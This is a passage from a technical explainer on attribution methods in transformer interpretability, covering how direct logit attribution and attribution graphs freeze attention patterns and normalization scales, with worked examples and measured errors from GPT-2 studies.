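# Frozen attention patterns and normalization scales in attribution graphs and direct logit attribution

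## What attribution methods hold fixed in a transformer, and why

Given some text, a large language model assigns a number to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Attribution methods break one of those numbers into a sum and assign each term to a part of the model or the prompt. Direct logit attribution does this for the parts that contribute directly to the output, such as single attention heads. Attribution graphs, which are newer and much larger, trace the sum back through the intermediate steps to the words of the prompt. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's weights and activations to work out how it produces its outputs.

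The function that a language model computes is not additive, so to get an exact sum of contributions, attribution methods hold certain internal quantities at the values they took on the prompt. Researchers call this freezing.

### The forward pass

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token into a vector by means of an embedding matrix. From then on every position in the text carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately. In most models the two alternate:

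$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $i$ is the position and $h$ runs over the attention heads of the layer. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final residual stream at a position is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers at that position. All the methods start from this sum.

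An attention head does two jobs. It first computes an attention score for each pair of positions, then passes the scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to one. The resulting weights are the attention pattern $A$. Finally the head uses these weights to add up information from the current and earlier positions:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

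Implementations also divide the score by the square root of the head's width. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the score, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ only in the last step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this separation. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. Some papers use "score" for the weight after the softmax.

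An induction head uses both the QK and OV circuits. If "Aunt Sally" appears earlier in a text that now ends in "Aunt", the head attends to "Sally" and raises the probability of "Sally" as the next word. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the QK circuit as matching the current token X with an earlier position preceded by X, and the OV circuit as turning "the token here is Y" into "say Y".

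Ignoring biases, an MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function $\varphi$ to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix: $\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\varphi(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$.

The formulas so far omit a step. Before each layer reads the residual stream, and again before the output, the model normalizes the vector. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, and many newer ones use the simpler RMSNorm. For a vector with $d$ entries and mean $\mu$,

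$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2+\epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2+\epsilon}}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator is the normalization scale. Every position has its own scale at every place where the model normalizes.

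After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives each token in the vocabulary a number called its logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logits and don't include this softmax.

### Where a sum of contributions breaks down

If the whole forward pass were linear, attribution would be trivial. The output for $a + b$ would be the output for $a$ plus the output for $b$, so each part would have a single contribution that didn't depend on what else was present. Much of the transformer is linear, including the additions to the residual stream, the OV circuit and the unembedding. Most of LayerNorm is too. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation and that the learned scale and bias vectors can be merged into the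 neighbouring weights, so the only nonlinear step is the division by the standard deviation.

Four operations spoil the picture:

- the softmax, in which a higher score for one position lowers the weight of all the others;
- the product of pattern and value, since both factors depend on the residual stream;
- the division by the normalization scale, which depends on the entire vector;
- the activation function inside the MLP.

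Suppose a residual stream with two entries is the sum of two parts, $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$, and the output is computed by applying RMSNorm (with $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon$ ignored) and adding the entries. The scale is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$ and the output is $7/3.54 \approx 1.98$. One natural way to measure $b$'s contribution is to delete it and rerun the computation. The scale then falls to 2.12 and the output to 1.41, a drop of 0.57. Deleting $a$ instead also lowers the output by 0.57. The two drops add up to 1.13, but the contributions should add up to the full output of 1.98.

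In an attention head the error can go the other way. Suppose a head gives two earlier positions scores of 2 and 0, so the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Before weighting, the content copied from the first position would add 1 to some logit, and the content from the second would add nothing. The head therefore adds 0.88, and deleting the copied content removes all of it. If a single component at the current position produced the entire score of 2, deleting that component instead makes both weights 0.5, which lowers the logit by 0.38. The two drops add up to 1.26, more than the head contributed.

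The arithmetic is correct in both cases. When two parts interact, some of the effect belongs to the pair, and the function doesn't determine how to divide it between them. We can either choose a rule for dividing it, such as averaging over orders of deletion, or remove the interaction by treating one of the factors as constant, which is what freezing does. With the scale held at 3.54, $a$ contributes 0.85 and $b$ contributes 1.13, and these sum to the correct total of 1.98. Any components would sum correctly, because a vector divided by a constant is linear in its parts. We can therefore use an exact total to check the arithmetic, but not to judge whether $b$ mattered as much as its contribution suggests.

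### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Treating the attention patterns and normalization scales as constants removes every nonlinearity on the list except the activation function. Freezing each MLP's output as well would restore linearity, but it would also cut every path that runs through an MLP, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Single MLP neurons also tend to respond to many unrelated things, so a sum over neurons is hard to interpret even when it is correct.

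Learned dictionaries address the second problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training penalizes both reconstruction error and total activation, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most entries of $z$ are zero on any given token. Each entry is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as surnames or text inside brackets. But a sparse autoencoder describes the vector at only one place in the model. Connecting a feature before an MLP to one after it still requires going through the MLP, and the strength of that connection changes with the input.

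A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position then becomes a product, $z_i\,(f^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot f^{\text{enc}}_{j})$. The first factor is the earlier feature's activation on this prompt. The second is the overlap between the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature reads, which is the same for every prompt. Using transcoders seems to sacrifice little interpretability. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky et al. judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

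The remaining nonlinearity is in the features, each of which stays at zero below a threshold. The input to a feature is linear before the threshold is applied, but an effect that passes through several features in a row can still switch one of them on or off.

Transcoders are also imperfect copies of the MLPs they replace. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, a version with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with transcoders, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts.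 This match is too poor to support claims about what the original model did, which is why a third quantity is frozen.

### What freezing removes from view

An attribution graph describes what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. This is the original model rewritten for one prompt, with transcoders in place of MLPs and with attention patterns, normalization scales and error terms held constant. It reproduces every activation and logit exactly on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Direct logit attribution takes each component's output as given and freezes only the final normalization scale.

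Freezing the **attention patterns** leaves the reasons a head attended where it did out of the graph. The graph shows information moving from "Sally" to the end of the sentence and attributes the prediction to the "Sally" token. It shows no influence from the earlier "Aunt", even though the head attended to "Sally" because the two occurrences of "Aunt" matched. In the numerical example above, the component that produced the score gets a contribution of zero through that head, although deleting it would have caused a drop of 0.38. When the 18-layer model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by shaping attention patterns, an effect the graph cannot represent.

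Freezing the **normalization scales** leaves out the way one part of the residual stream can shrink another's contribution by changing the scale. In the earlier example, $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$. If the output reads only the first entry, the frozen contribution of $b$ is zero, because its first entry is zero. But adding $b$ makes the whole vector longer, which lowers the normalized first entry from 1.41 to 0.85. This effect may be common in real models. The length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, and Ameisen and colleagues found the same in their 18-layer model. They cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner, who first observed the growth, that later layers use it to reduce the influence of old information without having to erase it. If that is right, attributions with frozen scales miss one of the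 ordinary ways that models discard information.

An **error term** is the difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction, recorded on the prompt and added back as a fixed vector. It influences later features and the logits, so the contributions add up correctly. Because it is frozen, nothing in the graph influences it, and the graph can't show what caused the part of the computation that the transcoder missed. How much this matters depends on the prompt.

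### How the practice developed

Elhage and colleagues presented freezing attention patterns as a thought experiment. They imagined running the model once to record the patterns, then running it again with those patterns forced into place, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. They studied small models with at most two layers and no MLPs, set normalization aside in the main analysis, and said that the activation function prevented them from treating MLP layers the same way.

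They proposed explaining the model's behaviour given the attention patterns, and separately explaining the patterns themselves. They did both, and found the mechanism of induction heads by analysing the patterns. An earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, and the induction head's QK circuit uses that information to find its target. If they had frozen the patterns and done no further analysis, they would have missed the earlier head's role.

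Later work more readily treated attention patterns as fixed than explained them. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to extend the linear analysis through MLP layers and kept the patterns fixed, citing Elhage and colleagues for the practice. They argued that the OV circuit alone is very informative because it determines what a head takes from each token. This seems a fair but partial defence, and they list the unexplained patterns among their limitations. They also treated LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant, which they estimated from the vector's length before and after the operation.

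In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a similar graph for GPT-2 Small, using transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs. After tracing an output through the frozen graph, they picked out the important attention weights and split the scores behind them into contributions from pairs of features, a procedure now known as QK attribution. On a text that repeats the word "WebM", the pairs that contributed most combined a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier one, which is the match an induction head requires.

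Ameisen and colleagues applied the approach to a commercial model, using cross-layer transcoders and explicit error terms, and left QK attribution to future work. They concentrated on case studies in which attention was not central, and report that in many other cases leaving out QK attribution made their graphs "essentially useless". The published examples were therefore chosen from cases that suit the method, and their success is little evidence of how well a frozen graph will work on an arbitrary prompt.

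Anyone who computes or reads such an attribution needs to find out which causes are missing and which credit is false. The missing causes can include the "Aunt" that influenced the attention pattern, the large vector that scaled down its neighbours, and whatever lies behind an error term. In the first numerical example, $b$ received a credit of 1.13, although deleting it lowers the output by only 0.57. A component can also receive full credit for a contribution that a later layer cancels.

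## Computing direct logit attribution and checking the frozen normalization scale

Direct logit attribution (DLA) can divide a logit among whole attention and MLP layers, single heads, or single neurons. It needs one run of the model and no gradients. Because DLA freezes only the final normalization scale, it is the easiest case in which to measure how freezing changes an attribution. If the final residual stream has been stored, we can compute the exact effect of removing a component from it and compare that with the DLA value.

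### The procedure

Researchers often compute DLA with TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda created for inspecting language models. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* documents the functions, using the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the" and the answer "road". The steps are these:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its activations, including the final normalization scale $s$ at the last position.
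2. Split the final residual stream at that position into components: the embeddings, the output of each attention head, the output of each MLP layer, and the bias vectors that the layers add.
3. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract from each component the mean of its own entries. With RMSNorm, skip this step.
4. Divide every component by the stored scale $s$.
5. Multiply the learned vector $\gamma$ of the final normalization into the token's unembedding vector $u_t$. The result, $w_t = \gamma \odot u_t$, is the token's output direction. Take its dot product with each component. To compare two tokens, use the difference of their output directions.
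6. Add up the results and compare the total with the logit that the model produced.

As a formula, with $\bar{c}$ for the mean of the component's entries (zero in the case of RMSNorm) and $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of ones:

$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{w_t \cdot (c - \bar{c}\,\mathbf{1})}{s}, \qquad \text{logit}_t = \sum_c \text{DLA}_t(c) + \text{constant}_t$$

The constant comes from the normalization's bias $\beta$ and the unembedding's bias, if it has one. It is the same on every prompt and is not attributed to any component.

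In this small example, the residual stream has four entries. The embedding contributes $(2, 0, 1, 1)$, one head adds $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and one MLP layer adds $(2, 2, 1, -1)$, for a total of $(8, 2, 2, 0)$. Subtracting the mean of 3 gives $(5, -1, -1, -3)$. The normalization scale is the standard deviation, which is 3. Let $\gamma = (2, 1, 1, 1)$ and $\beta = 0$, and let the unembedding vectors be $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ for "road" and $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ for "street". Multiplying each vector elementwise by $\gamma$ gives the output directions $(2, 0, 0, -1)$ and $(2, 0, -1, 0)$.

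| Component | Output minus its mean | "road" | "street" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Head | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0 |
| MLP | (1, 1, 0, −2) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total | (5, −1, −1, −3) | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0.67 |

The head supplies more than half of the logit for "road" but doesn't make "road" more likely than "street". Which of these facts matters depends on the question. The TransformerLens documentation calls the choice of tokens "both important and difficult" and advises looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary as well.

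Every component has to be normalized with the stored scale, because that scale is computed from the entire residual stream at a position. Normalizing each component separately would give small and large components the same length, and their contributions would no longer sum to the logit.

Leaving out $\gamma$ in the example gives a total of 2.67 for "road", and leaving out the subtraction of the mean gives 5.33. Both mistakes also change the components' relative contributions. For example, $\gamma$ weights each entry of the vector differently, so without it the MLP's share of the logit rises from 31% to 38%. The usual safeguard is to build both steps into the weights before running anything, by multiplying $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix and removing the mean from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. This leaves the model's output unchanged. Older versions of TransformerLens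 did this by default when loading a model. Version 3.0 keeps the raw weights and leaves the conversion to the user, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that DLA on raw weights gives "different (wrong) attributions". A script written for the old default needs to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to reproduce its earlier numbers.

The older default also centred the unembedding, which means subtracting the vocabulary's average output direction from every token's. This shifts all logits at a position by the same amount, so probabilities and attributions of logit differences stay the same. But attributions of a single logit can change completely. If "road" and "street" were the whole vocabulary, centring would turn the head's 2.33 into zero. Readers therefore need to know whether the unembedding was centred to interpret a claim that a head "contributes 2.33 to the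 logit".

Position is another source of mistakes, and the documentation's own example contains one. The example computes attributions for ten components at seven positions and finds the largest of the seventy numbers, but its code treats that number's index in the flattened list as a component index. The index is 5, counting from zero, so the example names the attention output of layer 3 as the most important component. The number actually belongs to the token embedding at the second-to-last position, which can't contribute directly to the prediction of "road". Selecting the last position first avoids the problem.

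The final check, comparing the total with the model's logit, catches a missing $\gamma$, a missing mean or a wrong scale. The check is weaker if the list of components includes the "remainder" that TransformerLens can add to a list of heads or neurons. The library computes the remainder as the residual stream minus the sum of the other components, so the total is right even if someone left out a head or counted it twice. Listing the embeddings, heads, MLP layers and biases explicitly is safer.

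### Deriving the gap between DLA and removal

To find out what a single component did, we can remove the component $c$ from the final residual stream $r$, recompute the normalization, and see how the logit changes. All the other components' outputs stay as they were, so this is the component's direct effect. From here on, let the vectors already have their means subtracted, and let $s$ and $s'$ be the scales before and after the removal:

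$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{w \cdot r}{s} - \frac{w \cdot (r-c)}{s'}$$

Subtracting and adding $w\cdot(r-c)/s$ separates the change into two parts:

$$\text{direct effect} = \underbrace{\frac{w \cdot c}{s}}_{\text{DLA}} \;+\; w \cdot (r-c)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

DLA consists of only the first term, which is what the component itself writes in the output direction. The second term is the change in the other components' contributions when the scale changes.

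The residual stream from the earlier two-part example, $r = (3, 4)$, shows how badly this can fail. Let $w = (1, 0)$, and let the scale be the length of $r$, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor. The scale is then 5 and the output is 0.6.

| Component removed | What remains | New scale | New output | DLA | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
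| (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 4) | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| (0, −4) | (3, 8) | 8.54 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |

The component $(0, 4)$ is a missed cause, as before. DLA gives it zero, yet it lowers the output from 1 to 0.6. DLA falsely credits $(1.5, 2)$ with 0.3. This component is exactly half of the residual stream, so removing it leaves a vector that points the same way, and normalization restores the length, leaving the output unchanged. In the third case, DLA gets the sign wrong. The fourth component cancels part of what the others wrote, which shortens the vector and raises the output. DLA misses this effect too.

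In the second case, the other half of the residual stream is also $(1.5, 2)$ and also has a direct effect of zero, although the two halves together produce the entire output. The credit of 0.3 is wrong as a prediction of the effect of removing one half, but it is a reasonable description of how the sum of 0.6 is made up.

One might hope that the gap disappears when the components are small, since a small component can hardly change the scale. It doesn't, at least relative to the component's own contribution. For a small $c$, a first-order expansion gives

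$$\text{direct effect} \approx \frac{w \cdot c}{s} - \frac{w \cdot r}{s}\cdot\frac{r \cdot c}{\|r\|^2}$$

The correction is the whole logit (apart from the constant) multiplied by the share of the residual stream that the component supplies along the stream's own direction. When we halve the component, we halve both terms. A one-twentieth slice of $r$, $(0.15, 0.2)$, gets a credit of 0.03 and still has a direct effect of zero. The ratio of the correction to the DLA value depends only on angles:

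$$\frac{\cos(w, r)\,\cos(r, c)}{\cos(w, c)}$$

So splitting layers into heads and heads into neurons doesn't make it any safer to freeze the normalization scale. The error is relatively large for components that point along the residual stream and for those that write little in the output direction. It also grows with the logit, so centring the unembedding changes the size of the error as well as the attribution.

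### Measurements in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap between DLA and the direct effect in GPT-2 Small. They computed both for each of the model's 144 attention heads, using the logit of the correct next token, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the text dataset The Pile. The average absolute difference between the two was 49.07% of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%.

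That is a large error for a method whose parts sum exactly, though its size can vary between settings. The measure pools all heads and tokens, so we can't use it to determine how often DLA identifies the wrong head as most important. It also concerns single logits, and errors in logit differences could be smaller or larger. Baroni and colleagues removed each head's output completely, which can change the scale more than replacing the output with a typical value would.

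They then repeated the comparison on GPT-2 Small after removing LayerNorm, and the error was 0.00%. This was guaranteed, because replacing the scale with a constant makes $s$ equal $s'$ and the second term zero. The informative comparison is with a control model that they fine-tuned for the same number of steps while keeping LayerNorm. Its error was 57.85%, so fine-tuning alone does not bring DLA closer to the direct effect.

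To remove normalization, Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each normalization with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model, so they converted one normalization at a time and fine-tuned in between. They first converted those before the MLP layers, then those before the attention heads, and lastly the model's final normalization. They also added a training penalty for variation in the scale between positions. The process took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models they converted.

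The converted models predict text slightly worse than the originals. On a filtered version of The Pile, the converted small model's cross-entropy loss was 2.876, against 2.790 for the original, so the geometric mean of the probability it assigns to the correct token is about 8% lower. For the XL model, the difference in loss was only 0.025. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the converted XL model's average loss was 130, against 2.44 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Its median loss was close to the original's.

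Overconfidence is a more general drawback. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

The conversion also changed the model's internals. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's residual stream vector is almost ten times as long as other tokens' vectors, and this difference largely disappears in the converted model. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. DLA is exact for the converted model, but that model differs somewhat from the original. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using converted models as stand-ins for the originals, and they haven't tried the procedure on more recent models. Removing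 LayerNorm also didn't improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a change from gradients.

Researchers who build their own small models can leave out normalization, so DLA needs no frozen scale. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) omits it to study how MLP design affects what attention does in models trained on arithmetic. On modular addition, DLA attributes 88% to 99% of the correct logit to the MLP layers. On another addition task, it attributes about 60% to attention in one of the designs. In comparison runs with RMSNorm, the qualitative patterns persisted but the differences between designs shrank. This is modest evidence that such patterns, though not their sizes, carry over to normalized models. The evidence comes from toy models, and large language models still train with normalization.

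An earlier check on GPT-2 Small was more reassuring. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which the model correctly assigns more probability to end years above 32. To see which years' logits a component raises, they multiplied its output by the unembedding matrix without dividing by any scale. The outputs of MLP layers 9 and 10 raised the logits for years after the start year but not for those before it.

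Hanna and colleagues knew that the final LayerNorm might distort these results, so they compared them with direct effects in an appendix. For the most important neurons of MLP layer 10, they replaced each neuron's direct contribution to the output with its contribution when the start year ends in "01". They then recomputed the final LayerNorm and recorded the change in each year's logit. For the top three neurons, and for the top ten together, the pattern across years was the same as before and only the magnitudes differed.

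The two studies are compatible. Baroni and colleagues counted errors in magnitude, while Hanna and colleagues looked only at the shape of a heatmap. The interventions also differ. Swapping in the neuron's output from a nearly identical prompt probably changes the length of the residual stream much less than deleting a head does, and the second term of the formula depends on that change. The greater-than neurons also write strongly in the directions of particular years, and the ratio of angles shows that the frozen scale distorts DLA least for such components. The greater-than study therefore doesn't show that DLA is reliable for a component about which nothing is known.

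### Neurons that work through the scale

The component $(0, 4)$ in the two-dimensional example has counterparts in real models. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights and almost no influence on any particular token's logit. Training penalizes large weights, so it seemed odd that these would stay large without serving a purpose. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained what these "entropy neurons" do in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

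The unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream to nearly zero, so anything a component writes there has almost no effect on the logits by itself. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these dimensions. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger scale and all the logits (apart from their constant terms) shrink together.

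Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits 4 and 2, so the first has a probability of 0.88. If an entropy neuron raises the normalization scale by a quarter, the logits become 3.2 and 1.6, and the probability falls to 0.83. DLA nevertheless gives the neuron roughly zero for both tokens' logits and for the difference between them.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss twice, once with the final LayerNorm's denominator recomputed as usual and once with it held at its original value. These neurons are in the last MLP layer, so no later attention or MLP layer is affected, and the difference between the two measurements isolates the effect of the scale. They tested six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text.

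For the random neurons the two measurements didn't differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed a great deal, and in some cases the measurement with a frozen scale captured only a small fraction of the effect. (Stolfo and colleagues call the frozen measurement the "direct effect". Baroni and colleagues use the same term for the version with a live scale, as this text does. It is worth checking which one a paper means.)

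The result for the random neurons is favorable for DLA, and it is compatible with an error of 49%. A loss depends only on differences between logits, so an error that is the same for all tokens doesn't affect it. Replacing one neuron's activation with its average is also a smaller intervention than deleting a head. The results suggest that a frozen scale does little harm for a typical final-layer neuron, more for whole heads, and a great deal for a small group of specialized neurons.

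Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In repetitive text, induction heads make the model very confident about the next word, and entropy neurons lower that confidence. This increases the loss slightly when the model is right and reduces it a lot when the model is wrong. Someone who used DLA to study how a model lowers its confidence would therefore overlook neurons responsible for much of the effect.

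Baroni and colleagues' converted models provide a second test, because such neurons should have no effect without a live scale. The researchers identified the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which they call confidence neurons, and replaced each one's activation with its average. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the converted one. Ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened the effect considerably, so removing LayerNorm accounts for only part of the change. Still, the effect's disappearance from the converted model agrees with what Stolfo and colleagues found by freezing the denominator. Disabling these neurons may also explain part of the converted models' overconfidence, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that other factors contribute.

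Holding the scale fixed during an intervention is also useful in earlier layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) freezes the scale of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small to distinguish rescaling alone from cases in which other heads take over the function of a removed head.

### When the error matters

The direct effect can be computed from the stored residual stream alone, by subtracting the component, normalizing what is left, and multiplying by the unembedding. Checking all the heads of GPT-2 Small takes 144 of these small calculations and no further runs of the model. If DLA and the direct effect agree in sign and roughly in size, the frozen scale is harmless for that component. If they don't, both numbers belong in the write-up.

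The direct effects can't simply replace DLA, because the effects of separate deletions don't add up to the output. The problem is worse among small components because scaling the whole residual stream doesn't change the normalized vector, so the first-order effects of all the components sum to zero. Measuring the effect of removing a group of heads therefore requires removing the whole group at once. The heads' DLA values do add up to the group's DLA, but that value also differs from the group's direct effect.

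All components at a position share the same frozen scale, so the scale affects the magnitudes of their DLA values but not their ranking. For this reason, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) leaves the final scale out of its score, which multiplies what a head writes by the answer token's unembedding vector. The score is used to find heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the question and the fact share no words.

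This is right within one step. But the scale varies from step to step, and the score is an average over many steps and texts, so steps whose residual stream has a large norm count for more than their influence on the logits warrants. The formula also omits $\gamma$, which can change the ranking even within a step unless the unembedding already contains it.

The ranking nevertheless found heads that matter. When Gema and colleagues disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, by replacing the vectors that determine where they attend with averages, the score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by the best competing method, which is based on attention patterns, left it at 0.292. The order of individual heads is less reliable. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three of ten in Gemma-3-12B, also ranked in the top ten in a causal test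 that changed activations one head at a time. That test includes effects that pass through later layers, so the frozen scale can't be the only cause of the mismatch. Gema and colleagues conclude that their list identifies a group of heads that jointly cause retrieval and shouldn't be used as a list of individually essential heads. It seems sensible to read most DLA rankings the same way.

**Logit differences** are often safer than single logits. For two tokens A and B, the error is

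$$(w_A - w_B)\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

If the other components give the two tokens equal logits, the error is zero however much the scale changes. If they already give A a much higher logit, a component can shrink the gap substantially just by increasing the residual stream's norm. A logit difference between close competitors is therefore a good target for DLA, unlike one between an obvious answer and an absurd one.

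**Probabilities** can't be explained by DLA alone. Changing the normalization scale affects the logits like changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. It can considerably alter the probability of the most likely token without changing which token that is. Continuing the attribution through the final softmax doesn't easily solve this. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which presents a related attribution method that also stops at the logits, points out that the softmax's gradient vanishes when the model is very confident, which would leave almost nothing to distribute among the components. Anyone making a claim about confidence, entropy or loss should instead intervene with a live scale, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

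When the aim is to compare two kinds of prompt, the scale can also appear as an item in its own right. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies two-layer models that infer a hidden cause from its observed effects. It asks why the log-odds for the cause change when a sequence contains two agreeing effects in place of one. Apart from a constant, the log-odds are a numerator, to which every component contributes linearly, divided by the final scale. The growth of the average log-odds is therefore a product of two factors, and in logarithms the factors add up:

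$$\log F = \log F_w + \log F_\sigma$$

Here $F_w$ is the growth of the average numerator and $F_\sigma$ is the factor due to normalization. If the numerator grows by a factor of 1.5 while the scale grows by a uniform factor of 1.2, the log-odds grow by a factor of 1.25, and the two logarithmic terms are 0.41 and −0.18. We can divide the numerator further among the embedding, attention and MLP outputs, as in ordinary DLA. Listing normalization separately shows that the components' total contribution to the numerator grew by 50% and that the longer residual stream offset part of this growth. To find out which component lengthened the stream, we still have to remove the components and recompute the scale.

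## Building an attribution graph and reading its error terms

Direct logit attribution does not show what in the prompt produced a component's output. An attribution graph divides the logit among transcoder features, then divides each feature's input in the same way, and continues back to the prompt's tokens. Most later graphs follow the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, which is to train a transcoder, build a local replacement model for the prompt, run a backward pass from each node, read off the edges, and prune the graph.

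### From the transcoder to the local replacement model

Training the cross-layer transcoder takes most of the effort. At each layer $\ell$ an encoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes feature activations $a^\ell$. Every feature has a separate decoder vector for each MLP output it writes to, so the reconstruction of an MLP output draws on features from all layers up to that point:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

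JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between the reconstructions and the true MLP outputs, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|d_i\|\,a_i\right)$$

Here $\|d_i\|$ is the length of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Ameisen and colleagues averaged 88 active features per token in their 18-layer model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that outsiders could train their own transcoder on one H100 GPU in about 210 hours for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

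The remaining steps are cheap, but they start afresh for every prompt. The local replacement model comes about as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record every MLP input and output, attention pattern and normalization scale.
2. Run the transcoder on the recorded MLP inputs to find out which features are active, and how strongly.
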